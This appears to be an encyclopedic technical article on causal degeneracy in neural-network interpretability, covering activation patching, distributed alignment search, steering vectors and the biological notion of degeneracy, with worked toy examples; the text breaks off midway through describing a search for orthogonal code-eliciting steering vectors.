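# Causal degeneracy in neural networks: when several separate subspaces do the same job

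## Activations, subspaces and the interventions used to test them

Causal degeneracy in an artificial neural network is the case in which two or more non-overlapping subspaces of the network's internal activity each pass the same causal test for the same function. The question comes up in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Interpretability researchers often report finding the place where a network represents some concept, such as a single direction for the sentiment of a text. Their usual evidence is that changing the activity there changes the network's behaviour. If the network is degenerate, the same experiment would also have succeeded elsewhere, so it does not show that the place they found is the only one. The term "causal degeneracy" has no settled definition, and researchers discuss the matter under other names, such as non-identifiability,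 redundancy and non-unique circuits.

### The residual stream

For a given input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of d numbers, called the activation, which researchers treat as a vector h. Activation space is the space of all possible vectors h at one layer and, in a language model, at one position in the text.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through all its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that represents the token alone. Attention heads move information between positions, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position separately, and both add their outputs to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the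 embedding and all earlier outputs.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works in 64 or 128. So two heads can write to subspaces that don't overlap, and what a head adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. *Talking Heads* traces features that pass from early to late layers through subspaces of very few dimensions, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

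Later layers alter the effect of a change made early in the residual stream. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* works through the case of adding a vector v at one layer. Every later MLP and normalisation step is non-linear, so each adds something different from what it would have added without v, and the final change is neither v nor any simple function of v. Researchers therefore have to run the network to find the effect of an intervention, because they can't work it out from the architecture.

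### Directions, subspaces and projection

A direction is a vector v of length 1. The dot product of v and h is the coordinate of h along v. A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, and the smallest nonzero subspace is spanned by a single direction.

To work with a subspace of k dimensions, take k perpendicular unit vectors that span it and make them the columns of a matrix U. The projection onto the subspace is then

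P = UUᵀ

and Ph is the part of h that lies inside it. Multiplying by Uᵀ gives the k coordinates, and multiplying by U turns them back into a vector in the full space. The rest, h − Ph, lies in the orthogonal complement, which consists of everything perpendicular to the subspace.

Suppose activation space has two dimensions, v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1). The coordinate of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so Ph is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). The two pieces add up to h, as they would for any v, including one picked at random.

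### Why look for directions at all

Single neurons would be more convenient units, but many are polysemantic, meaning that each takes part in several unrelated functions. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space rather than as individual neurons. An early hint came from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis by giving each concept its own vector and defining the activation h as the sum of the vectors of all the concepts present.

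*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on it. Many of these papers simply assume it to justify a linear method.

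Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that researchers use "direction" for different mathematical objects that are all stored as lists of d numbers. Suppose a feature shifts activations by (1, 1), and a detector for it adds the two coordinates, so its weights are also (1, 1). If we rescale the first coordinate so that its values double, the shift becomes (2, 1), but the detector's weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same reading, so the two lists matched only because of the original units.

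### What a linear probe shows

The detector in that example is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activation. A researcher records activations for many labelled inputs, fits a weight vector w so that the dot product of w and h separates the labels, and checks the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

High probe accuracy shows that a linear readout can extract the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews why it doesn't show more than that. Probes reach respectable scores even on networks with random weights, so an accuracy figure means little without a baseline. A probe may also memorise its training labels, which researchers check by scrambling the labels and measuring accuracy again. The main problem, which these controls don't solve, is that the probe and the network are separate systems, so the network may not use what the probe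 extracts. In one experiment Belinkov describes, researchers trained models on data where a property could not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property.

Low probe accuracy is also unreliable evidence that a network doesn't represent something. Lee and colleagues describe a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62–75% accurate. When the researchers probed instead for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

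### Interventions

To test whether the network uses a subspace, researchers change the activation in that subspace partway through a run and let the remaining layers continue from the altered vector. The table uses v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1) from above, along with an average activation μ = (5, 0) and a source activation (7, 1) from another input.

| Intervention | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
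| Ablation to zero | h − Ph | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Ablation to the average | h − Ph + Pμ | (2.6, 1.8) |
| Keeping only the subspace | Ph | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Interchange | h_base − P h_base + P h_source | (3.8, 3.4) |
| Steering, with α = 3 | h + αv | (3.8, 3.4) |

Ablation removes the subspace's contribution. Keeping only the subspace severely disrupts a language model because it removes everything else, including information about grammar. A less disruptive variant sets the complement to its average.

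An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace with its value from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the general procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, uses them to overwrite the chosen activations while running the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any effect of the swap has to do with the landmark and not with English or questions of location in general, which ablation does not control for.

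Steering moves the activation a fixed distance along v. For a single direction, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write interchange as the base activation plus (p_source − p_base)v, where each p is a coordinate along v. Interchange is therefore steering by an amount that depends on the pair of inputs. In the table, the two land on the same point because that amount is 5 − 2 = 3, which equals α. They differ for the base (4, 2), whose coordinate is 4. Interchange still brings the coordinate to 5, a value that a real input produced, while steering with α = 3 takes it to 7, which perhaps no input ever produces.

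So interchange and steering can give different results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a part of the network that has the same value on every input. Interchange there replaces the value with an identical one, so it has no effect, yet steering may still change the behaviour a great deal. Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output, but not whether the network ever uses that direction on its own.

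Interchange can also produce unrealistic activations, because it joins pieces of two activations that may never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show this with a disc of radius r that contains all the natural activations of some class. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the edge of the disc, gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They also measured such departures in real models under several common methods. Some departures are harmless because they fall in the null space, the directions along which a change does not affect the output.

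### Distributed alignment search

All these formulas take P as given. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning P.

1. Write down a simple algorithm for the task, with an intermediate variable that the network might compute.
2. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions k.
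3. Draw pairs of inputs, a base and a source. For each pair, work out from the algorithm what the answer to the base would be if the variable had its value from the source.
4. Rotate both activations with a rotation matrix, swap the first k coordinates, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay frozen.

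The directions that the rotation sends to those first k coordinates become the columns of U.

A toy network from the same paper shows why the rotation matters. It computes "x₁ and x₂" by rotating its two inputs by 20 degrees into two hidden neurons, adding the neurons and subtracting 1.8; a positive result means true. On the base input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. On the source input (1, 1), they hold 0.60 and 1.28. Giving the base the source's value of x₁ should produce "true". But copying over only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false, because x₁ is encoded at an angle to the neurons. If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the result is 0.08, which is true.

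The score for these interventions is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base–source pairs on which the network, after the swap, gives the same answer as the algorithm. A fair score uses pairs that were not used in training. It also needs to be compared with chance, because a swap that does nothing can score about 0.5 in a task with two equally common answers.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match in the same way (both equal or both unequal). DAS scored 1.00 in the first layer, compared with 0.60 for a search through groups of neurons, though these scores are on the training pairs. They also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which could not do the task. It scored no better than chance on small random networks, but above chance once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input.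 A wide enough space seems to contain directions that do the job to some extent even without training.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues apply most of these tools to sentiment in a real language model. They used five methods to fit directions on template film reviews, then swapped the coordinate along each direction between positive and negative prompts in the open model Pythia-1.4b. On template prompts with new adjectives, swapping along the DAS direction flipped the predicted sentiment every time, compared with 86% of the time for a probe's direction and never for a random direction. On sentences from real reviews, the rates were 53.5% for the DAS direction and 17% for the probe's. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying such sentences.

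Tigges and colleagues interpret the five directions as noisy estimates of a single direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) range from 0.73 to 0.99. Their interpretation is reasonable, but a cosine of 0.73 corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees, and although the five methods agree on one direction, they were not used to search for a second.

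### Sufficient and necessary

If a lamp has two switches wired in parallel, current can reach the bulb through either one. When both are off, turning on either switch lights the lamp, so each is sufficient. When both are on, turning off just one leaves the lamp lit, so neither is necessary.

With the switches in series, the results reverse. If both are off, turning on only one doesn't light the lamp, so neither switch is sufficient. If both are on, turning off either one puts the lamp out, so each is necessary.

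A subspace is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour under a stated intervention, and necessary if the behaviour is lost without it. Heimersheim and Nanda match these properties to the two directions of patching. Denoising copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, which tests sufficiency. Noising copies them the other way, which tests necessity, as ablation also does. Neither result implies the other. Noising parallel switches one at a time makes it look as if neither matters. Conversely, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a search that denoises components in turn can discard half of a series circuit.

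Some components of real networks can partly replace others. When researchers ablate certain attention heads in GPT-2 that copy a name to the output, "backup" heads that had been doing little make up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% of the original contribution, which leaves a visible loss of about 30%.

A "sufficient" component also may not perform the whole computation. A component late in the network can restore the behaviour by itself because its saved activation already contains the results of all the earlier steps, which were still needed to produce that activation.

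Each of these tests covers only the subspace the researcher chose or, with DAS, the one where the optimisation happened to stop. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that v may not be the only location where a feature is represented. Their main result is that a swap can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, one that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, a successful test on one direction leaves thousands of others untested, so it doesn't show whether intervening on another subspace would also have worked.

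## What it means for two subspaces to do the same job

Two subspaces can both pass one causal test but give different results on another, so calling a network degenerate means little without specifying the test.

### A working definition

Causal degeneracy has four parameters:

1. The function: which variable the subspace should carry, and what the network should output for each of its values.
2. The intervention: ablation, keeping only the subspace, interchange or steering, with a rule for what happens to the rest of the activation.
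3. The set of inputs on which the researcher runs the intervention.
4. The tolerance ε: the share of cases that may go wrong before the subspace fails.

A subspace passes if, after the intervention, the network gives the required output in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases. A network is causally degenerate, relative to these four choices, if two non-overlapping subspaces at the same layer and position both pass. The subspaces must be at the same layer because a value usually travels through many layers, so a subspace at layer 5 and its continuation at layer 20 are part of the same route.

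The formal theory of causal abstraction also defines abstraction relative to an alignment. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables in language models, defines an alignment as a pairing of each variable in a hypothesised algorithm with features of the network. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network under that alignment if every interchange on the algorithm gives the same output as its counterpart on the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also requires different variables to have disjoint locations. Neither condition forbids a second alignment that puts the same variable somewhere else. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) predicts that complex models will have several distinct abstractions that are all fully correct.

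Both subspaces must perform the same function, not merely a similar one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes two nearly perpendicular subspaces that don't meet this condition, in transformers that infer a task from examples in the prompt. Intervening on one subspace removed close to 100% of the model's gain from the examples on unfamiliar tasks but barely affected the main training tasks. The paper reports a double dissociation, meaning that each intervention damages one kind of task and spares the other, so both subspaces matter causally but do different jobs.

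A narrow set of inputs can hide a difference between two subspaces. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which raise the probability of country names. The two would look interchangeable on some narrow sets of questions, but questions from other domains could reveal the difference.

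### When two subspaces overlap

Without a rule against overlap, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because adding an irrelevant direction to a subspace that passes usually gives a second subspace that also passes.

The weakest sensible rule for counting two subspaces as separate is that they share only the zero vector. A stricter rule is that they are orthogonal, meaning every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other. Principal angles measure where a pair lies between these. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in the first subspace and a unit vector in the second. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. If the columns of U form an orthonormal basis for the first subspace and the columns of V form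 one for the second, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

For example, in four dimensions, let the first subspace consist of all vectors (x, y, 0, 0), and let (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) span the second. Then UᵀV has a single nonzero entry, 0.6, and the principal angles are about 53 and 90 degrees. The subspaces share only the zero vector because the smallest angle is above 0 degrees, but they are not orthogonal because that angle is below 90 degrees.

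Sharing only the zero vector is a weak requirement. Two directions one degree apart meet it, and a researcher who fits the same direction twice on noisy data will get such a pair. Large angles are also easy to get. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which is within a degree of perpendicular.

Orthogonality also depends on the units of the coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if we double the first coordinate of every activation, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Only the units have changed, and the network can still compute the same function. If two subspaces share only the zero vector, they still do after any invertible linear change of coordinates. This condition is therefore the better choice for the definition, with the smallest principal angle and the units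 reported alongside it.

Requiring subspaces to be orthogonal can also hide structure. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines a network that receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at once and must report one or the other, depending on a context signal. The experimenters divided its activation space in several ways, set the motion part or the colour part to zero, and scored how selectively each ablation affected the matching decision. Divisions into single units or orthogonal subspaces scored near zero at every size. A division that allowed non-orthogonal subspaces reached about 0.28 at 15 dimensions.

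When two subspaces are not orthogonal, ablating one can damage content in the other. Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the activation is exactly v. Ablating u with the usual orthogonal projection leaves (0, 0.8), which damages the content along v. An oblique projection instead writes the activation as a multiple of u plus a multiple of v, and deletes only the multiple of u. Here that multiple is 0, so nothing changes. The two procedures can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of subspaces, so researchers reporting an ablation should state which one they used.

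The geometry of two subspaces doesn't determine whether they hold independent information. Perpendicular subspaces can carry values that agree on every input, as in the next example.

### Two copies and three readers

Suppose a network works out a value y, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and writes it into two perpendicular coordinates, a and b. On ordinary inputs a = b = y. Ablation sets a copy to 0, which is also its average. The rest of the network, the reader, has to recover y, and it could do so in several ways:

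- The adding reader outputs the sign of a + b.
- The single-copy reader outputs the sign of a and ignores b.
- The fallback reader outputs a, or b if a is 0.

All three give the correct answer on every ordinary input. Each test in the table starts from a base input with y = +1. Interchange takes its values from a source input with y = −1, and steering adds −3 to one copy, so either test succeeds if the output is −1. "None" means the reader is left with 0 and gives no answer.

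| Test | (a, b) | Adding | Single-copy | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Keep only a (ablate b) | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Keep only b (ablate a) | (0, 1) | +1 | none | +1 |
| Ablate both | (0, 0) | none | none | none |
| Interchange a | (−1, 1) | none | −1 | −1 |
| Interchange b | (1, −1) | none | +1 | +1 |
| Steer a | (−2, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Steer b | (1, −2) | −1 | +1 | +1 |

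In the toy model, keeping only one copy is the same as ablating the other, because there are no other coordinates. In a real network, keeping only one copy also ablates everything else in the activation.

The adding and fallback readers are degenerate if the test is keeping only one copy, but only the adding reader is degenerate if the test is steering. None of the readers is degenerate if the test is interchange, which identifies a alone in the fallback and single-copy readers and neither copy in the adding reader. Ablations alone cannot distinguish the adding reader from the fallback reader, and interchanges alone cannot distinguish the fallback reader from the single-copy reader.

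Whether the copies count as degenerate also depends on the tolerance. In the adding reader, the sum a + b is 2 on the base input. Ablating one copy lowers it to 1, and an interchange that gives the copies opposite values lowers it to 0. Each copy therefore contributes half of the sum, but if we count correct answers instead, ablating either copy alone has no effect and ablating both causes a total loss of performance. If a shift of half the distance from 2 to −2 is enough to pass, the adding reader becomes degenerate under interchange.

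Mueller brings terms for these arrangements from the philosophy of causation to interpretability. The adding reader is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are present at once and each would have been enough to produce the effect, like two parallel switches that are both on. The fallback reader is a case of preemption, in which one cause acts and keeps the other from mattering, as when a rock breaks a bottle just before a second rock would have hit it. The backup heads of GPT-2 also roughly fit this description.

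Mueller says that simple ablation would reveal the preempting cause and miss only the one in reserve. That is true with backup heads, because they make up for only part of the loss. But the fallback reader's reserve copy is perfect, so ablating a changes nothing, and an interchange is needed to show that the network normally reads a. Mueller's remedy identifies more causes than ablation alone, because it counts a component as a cause if ablating it harms the behaviour or if injecting activity into it produces the behaviour.

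In 2024, Mueller knew of preemption in large language models but of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller thought that the effects of parallel causes would often add up, with each cause contributing a measurable share. But researchers who build circuits usually discard effects below a cutoff, which brings back the all-or-nothing problem.

### Why interchange rarely finds two locations

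Interchange never found two locations in the toy, and the reason is general. The derivation that follows is original, not a published result.

We can divide the activation into three parts: A is the coordinates in one subspace, B is the coordinates in a second subspace that shares only the zero vector with the first, and R is everything else. We then choose two inputs, p and q, for which the variable has different values, so the network should give different answers.

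1. Patch A from q into p. The activation is now (A_q, B_p, R_p), and if A carries the variable, the network should give q's answer.
2. Patch B from p into q. The activation is now (A_q, B_p, R_q), and if B carries the variable, the network should give p's answer.

The two activations have the same A and B and differ only in R, yet they have to produce different answers. If R does not affect the output, at least one of the two patches must fail.

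This limits how high A and B can both score. Suppose the test uses only pairs whose answers differ, and uses each pair in both orders. If the output does not depend on R, at most one of the two patches succeeds for each pair, so the interchange accuracies of A and B add up to at most 1. If R changes the answer between the two mixed activations in a share ρ of pairs, the sum is at most 1 + ρ. So if two subspaces each score 0.9, R must change the answer in at least 80% of pairs. Test sets often include pairs whose answers agree, on which a patch that does nothing also succeeds. If half the pairs are of this kind and the output does not depend on R, two disjoint subspaces could each score 0.75.

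For a binary variable, we can specify what the output must look like. Let A, B and R each take the value + or −, depending on the input they came from.

| A | B | R | How it arises | Required output | A × B × R | A + B − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | ordinary input | + | + | 1 |
| − | − | − | ordinary input | − | − | −1 |
| − | + | + | patch A from − into + | − | − | −1 |
| + | − | + | patch B from − into + | − | − | −1 |
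| + | − | − | patch A from + into − | + | + | 1 |
| − | + | − | patch B from + into − | + | + | 1 |
| − | − | + | patch both from − into + | open | + | −3 |
| + | + | − | patch both from + into − | open | − | 3 |

In the first six rows, the required output is the product of the three signs. This is a parity, so changing any one sign reverses the answer. Both subspaces can therefore score perfectly only if the output behaves like a parity of A, B and R on every combination that an ordinary run or a single patch produces. In particular, the answer must be the opposite of R whenever A and B disagree.

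Single patches don't determine the last two rows. If the parity also holds for those rows, patching A and B together has no effect, which would be very odd for two locations of one variable. A network can avoid this by storing the value in all three of A, B and R and outputting the sign of A + B − R, which matches all six required rows and also responds correctly to the joint patch.

That formula can be written as A + (B − R). On ordinary inputs B and R cancel, so the network appears to read A, and B − R is a dormant pathway that a patch to B activates. The formula can equally be written as B + (A − R), which reverses the roles of A and B. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* uses a related toy model to argue that the input variable can align with one hidden unit in the original coordinates or with a different one after a rotation. Since A + B − R is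 linear, the output depends on only one direction of the activation, and both successful patches work by moving the activation along it.

Grant and colleagues call coordinates balanced subspaces when opposing weights cancel them. In their example, two coordinates hold (1, 1) for one input and (3, 3) for another, and they cancel in both cases. Patching only the second coordinate gives (1, 3), which doesn't cancel, so the patch changes the output even though the pair has no effect on the output for natural inputs. They consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models because it requires rows of weights that are exact multiples of each other, but inputs that vary in only a few dimensions could make it easier.

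The limit implies that if one subspace scores close to 1 on pairs with different answers, no disjoint subspace can also score high unless the remainder counteracts them in this way. But a subspace with a low score can still be a backup. In the fallback reader, a gets a perfect interchange score and b gets zero, although b can take over the whole job.

*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) proves a related result for linear causal models. If a high-level variable is a weighted sum of low-level ones, an intervention that sets the high-level variable must fix every low-level variable with a nonzero weight, because otherwise the sum still varies. For the adding reader, where y is (a + b)/2, this means setting both copies. Patching a and b together works for all three readers, and under interchange it is reasonable to treat the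 pair as one two-dimensional location.

### Terms that describe something else

Polysemanticity, where one unit has several functions, is the reverse of causal degeneracy, where several subspaces have the same function. Superposition fits more features into a space than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes this as feature directions not simply being the axes that the neurons define. Each feature in superposition may still have only one direction. Superposition makes interventions messier, because changing the activation along one feature's direction also shifts the coordinates of its neighbours.

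Redundancy, meaning duplication, is a special case of causal degeneracy as defined here. With the adding reader, a and b are duplicates because swapping them changes no test result. Either can also do the job alone with the fallback reader, but there they are not duplicates.

Some researchers use "redundancy" for a statistical quantity instead. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) defines it as the distance between the joint distribution of a set of variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For a and b, one common version of this measure gives 1 bit, because each copy has 1 bit of entropy and so does the pair. The result is the same for all three readers, since it depends only on what the copies contain, not on how the network uses them.

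A single code spread over many neurons is harder to distinguish from degeneracy. Suppose 100 neurons each hold y and the reader adds them up. One direction, with equal weight on all 100 neurons, carries the value, and removing a single neuron hardly matters. But the first 50 neurons alone are also enough, as are the last 50. This is the adding reader on a larger scale. It counts as degenerate if the test is keeping half the neurons, but not if the test is interchanging them. Bi and colleagues cite a finding that random subsets of a network's neurons do almost as well as the full set on later tasks. Either one spread-out code or many separate codes could produce that result.

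Different networks can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, an article on degeneracy in neuroscience, shows two simulated circuits that produce the same firing pattern with entirely different ion channels and synapses. Each circuit may still have only one mechanism for producing that pattern, so the definition of causal degeneracy requires the subspaces to be in the same network.

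In machine learning, causal degeneracy is most likely to be confused with degeneracy of weights. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls a network degenerate if many different settings of its parameters implement the same function. In an attention head, only the product of two weight matrices affects the output, so infinitely many pairs of matrices are equivalent. The paper lists linear dependence between activations as another source of degeneracy, and the two-copy toy has it. Suppose a reader computes w₁a + w₂b. Because a = b on ordinary inputs, any weights that add up to 2 give the same output on those inputs. The weights (1, 1) give the adding reader, which can use either copy, while (2, 0) gives the single-copy reader, which can use only a. Switching between equivalent weights can therefore change whether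 the network is causally degenerate, so weight degeneracy doesn't show whether a network is causally degenerate.

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) also measures directions in the space of weights. It counts how many are needed to recover a trained network's performance, using "student" networks that learned to imitate a fixed "teacher". Each neuron added to a student brought 21 parameters. It raised the number of directions needed by 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher, and by only 1.7 after that. The extra parameters were mostly unnecessary for the behaviour, but this doesn't establish that any variable has two locations in the activations.

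Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, use "degeneracy" in yet another sense. They inject random noise into a layer and call the layer degenerate to the extent that overlapping connections destroy information about where the noise came from. This kind of degeneracy is a property of all the connections between two layers, taken together, and its definition doesn't refer to any particular function.

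### Degeneracy in biology

Biologists were the first to use the term "degeneracy". In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The genetic code is the classic example, since several different codons specify the same amino acid. They argue that degeneracy is found throughout biology, at every level from genes to populations.

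The insistence on different structure is what separates degeneracy from redundancy, in which identical elements perform the function. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, put numbers on the distinction. Their measures use mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, restate the procedure: inject noise into a subset of the elements and compute the mutual information MI between that subset and the output O. Because the experimenter supplies the noise, any shared information reflects an effect of the subset on the output. For a system X of n elements, redundancy is

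R(X; O) = Σᵢ MI(Xᵢ; O) − MI(X; O)

and degeneracy is

D(X; O) = Σₖ [ ⟨MI(Xᵏ; O)⟩ − (k/n) MI(X; O) ]

where ⟨MI(Xᵏ; O)⟩ is the average over all subsets of k elements. R is high when the elements' separate contributions add up to more than the whole system provides. D is high when small subsets already provide more than their proportional share.

Suppose the perturbed copies in the toy are set to +1 or −1 at random and any other copy is left at 0. In the fallback reader, a alone gives 1 bit about the output, b alone gives 1 bit, and both together give 1 bit, so R = 1 and D = 0.5. In the single-copy reader, b gives 0 bits, and both measures are 0. With n = 2, the formula for D reduces to R/2 for any system, so the measures need at least three elements to separate degeneracy from redundancy. Much of the discussion of neural networks, however, concerns exactly two candidate subspaces.

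Neuroscientists also use degeneracy to explain why damage to two brain areas can cause a deficit greater than the sum of the deficits from damage to each, as *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) notes. The toy reproduces this pattern in the adding and fallback readers, which work as well as before after losing either copy but fail completely after losing both.

Probably the most useful lesson from biology for interpretability is that whether two mechanisms do the same job depends on the perturbation. Paclet and Duprat discuss a circuit in the crab's stomach that produces the same rhythm whether an experimenter stimulates a particular neuron or applies a peptide. A hormone affects the two rhythms differently, which shows that different mechanisms generate them, but a sensory input affects both in much the same way. Paclet and Duprat conclude that the mechanisms are degenerate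 relative to the hormone and redundant relative to the sensory input, and that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation. They compare it to solubility, which exists only relative to a solvent. Whether a mechanism is necessary also depends on which output counts as the function. A simulated arm without feedback from its tendons still moves smoothly but loses the three-phase burst of muscle activity that normally accompanies fast movements.

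The analogy with subspaces is loose in several places. Biologists start with elements that are already distinct, such as codons or neurons, whereas interpretability researchers choose subspaces from infinitely many. It is also unclear what would make two subspaces structurally different, because two directions in a residual stream are alike until one looks at which components write to them and read from them. Biology has a milder form of this problem. Paclet and Duprat point out that no two biological elements are exactly identical, so a strictly structural criterion would make nearly everything degenerate.

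The biological definition is also stricter in one respect. Paclet and Duprat count elements as degenerate only if they behave differently in some context outside the one where they were found to be equivalent. Causal degeneracy requires only that both subspaces pass the stated test, so it includes exact duplicates, which biologists would call redundant. Finding two subspaces that pass therefore doesn't show that a network has the benefits biologists associate with degeneracy, such as adaptability, because the two may be copies, and anything that changes the meaning of one copy will change the other in the same way.

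## How to search for a second subspace

Most methods for locating a function stop once they find one subspace that passes their test, so researchers seldom find a second unless they look for one. The obvious way to look is to repeat the search with the first subspace excluded.

### Find, forbid, repeat

1. Fix the function, the intervention, the inputs and the tolerance, then find a first subspace that passes.
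2. Forbid it, usually by requiring the next subspace to be orthogonal to it.
3. Optimise again for the same effect from a new random starting point.
4. Test the result on inputs that the optimisation didn't use. Record the size of the effect, the damage to unrelated behaviour and, for steering, the length of the vector.
5. Add the new subspace to the forbidden set and return to step 3, until the searches stop succeeding or no dimensions are left.

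The experimenter enforces the ban by subtracting the candidate's projection onto the span of the forbidden directions after every step of gradient descent. Suppose the only forbidden direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the candidate is (1, 0, 2) after a step. Its coordinate along the forbidden direction is 0.6, so its projection is (0.36, 0.48, 0). Subtracting that leaves (0.64, −0.48, 2), which is perpendicular to the forbidden direction. Iterative nullspace projection runs a similar loop with probes, but it is used to remove information rather than to find alternative subspaces.

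This search requires the subspaces to be orthogonal, but the definition of causal degeneracy only requires that they share no vector except zero. If a second subspace lies at 60 degrees to the first, the search can return only the part of it that is perpendicular to the first, and that part may not work by itself. Capping the cosine of the angle between the subspaces instead would allow the whole second subspace, but a loose cap would also allow tilted versions of the first. Rescaling the coordinates also changes which directions are perpendicular, and therefore which candidates the search excludes.

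The new vector also has to work alone. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added random perpendicular vectors to working steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two language models. The text scored almost the same as with the original vectors, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations in the two models. But each sum still contains the original vector, so the result doesn't show that any added vector could replace it.

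They also compared each steering vector with one they extracted by a different method, which is closer to a real search. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the scores again differed little. The −0.54 comes from sentiment in a Llama model, where the two vectors point in largely opposite directions. Their scores would also be similar if neither vector changed sentiment much, so a comparison between two steered runs needs an unsteered run as well.

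### Over 800 vectors that elicit code

The best-known result of such a search is a puzzle that Jacob G-W (2024) described in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The search used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open chat model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream.

The first vector came from MELBO, an existing method that needs no target behaviour. It searches for a vector of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. The experimenter then reads the model's outputs to see what the vector does. One such vector, of length 7, made the model respond in Python code to a question that didn't ask for any.

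Jacob G-W then searched for substitutes:

1. Add the original vector at layer 8, run the model on one prompt, and average the layer-16 activations over all the tokens. This average is the target.
2. Create a new vector to add at layer 8 in place of the original.
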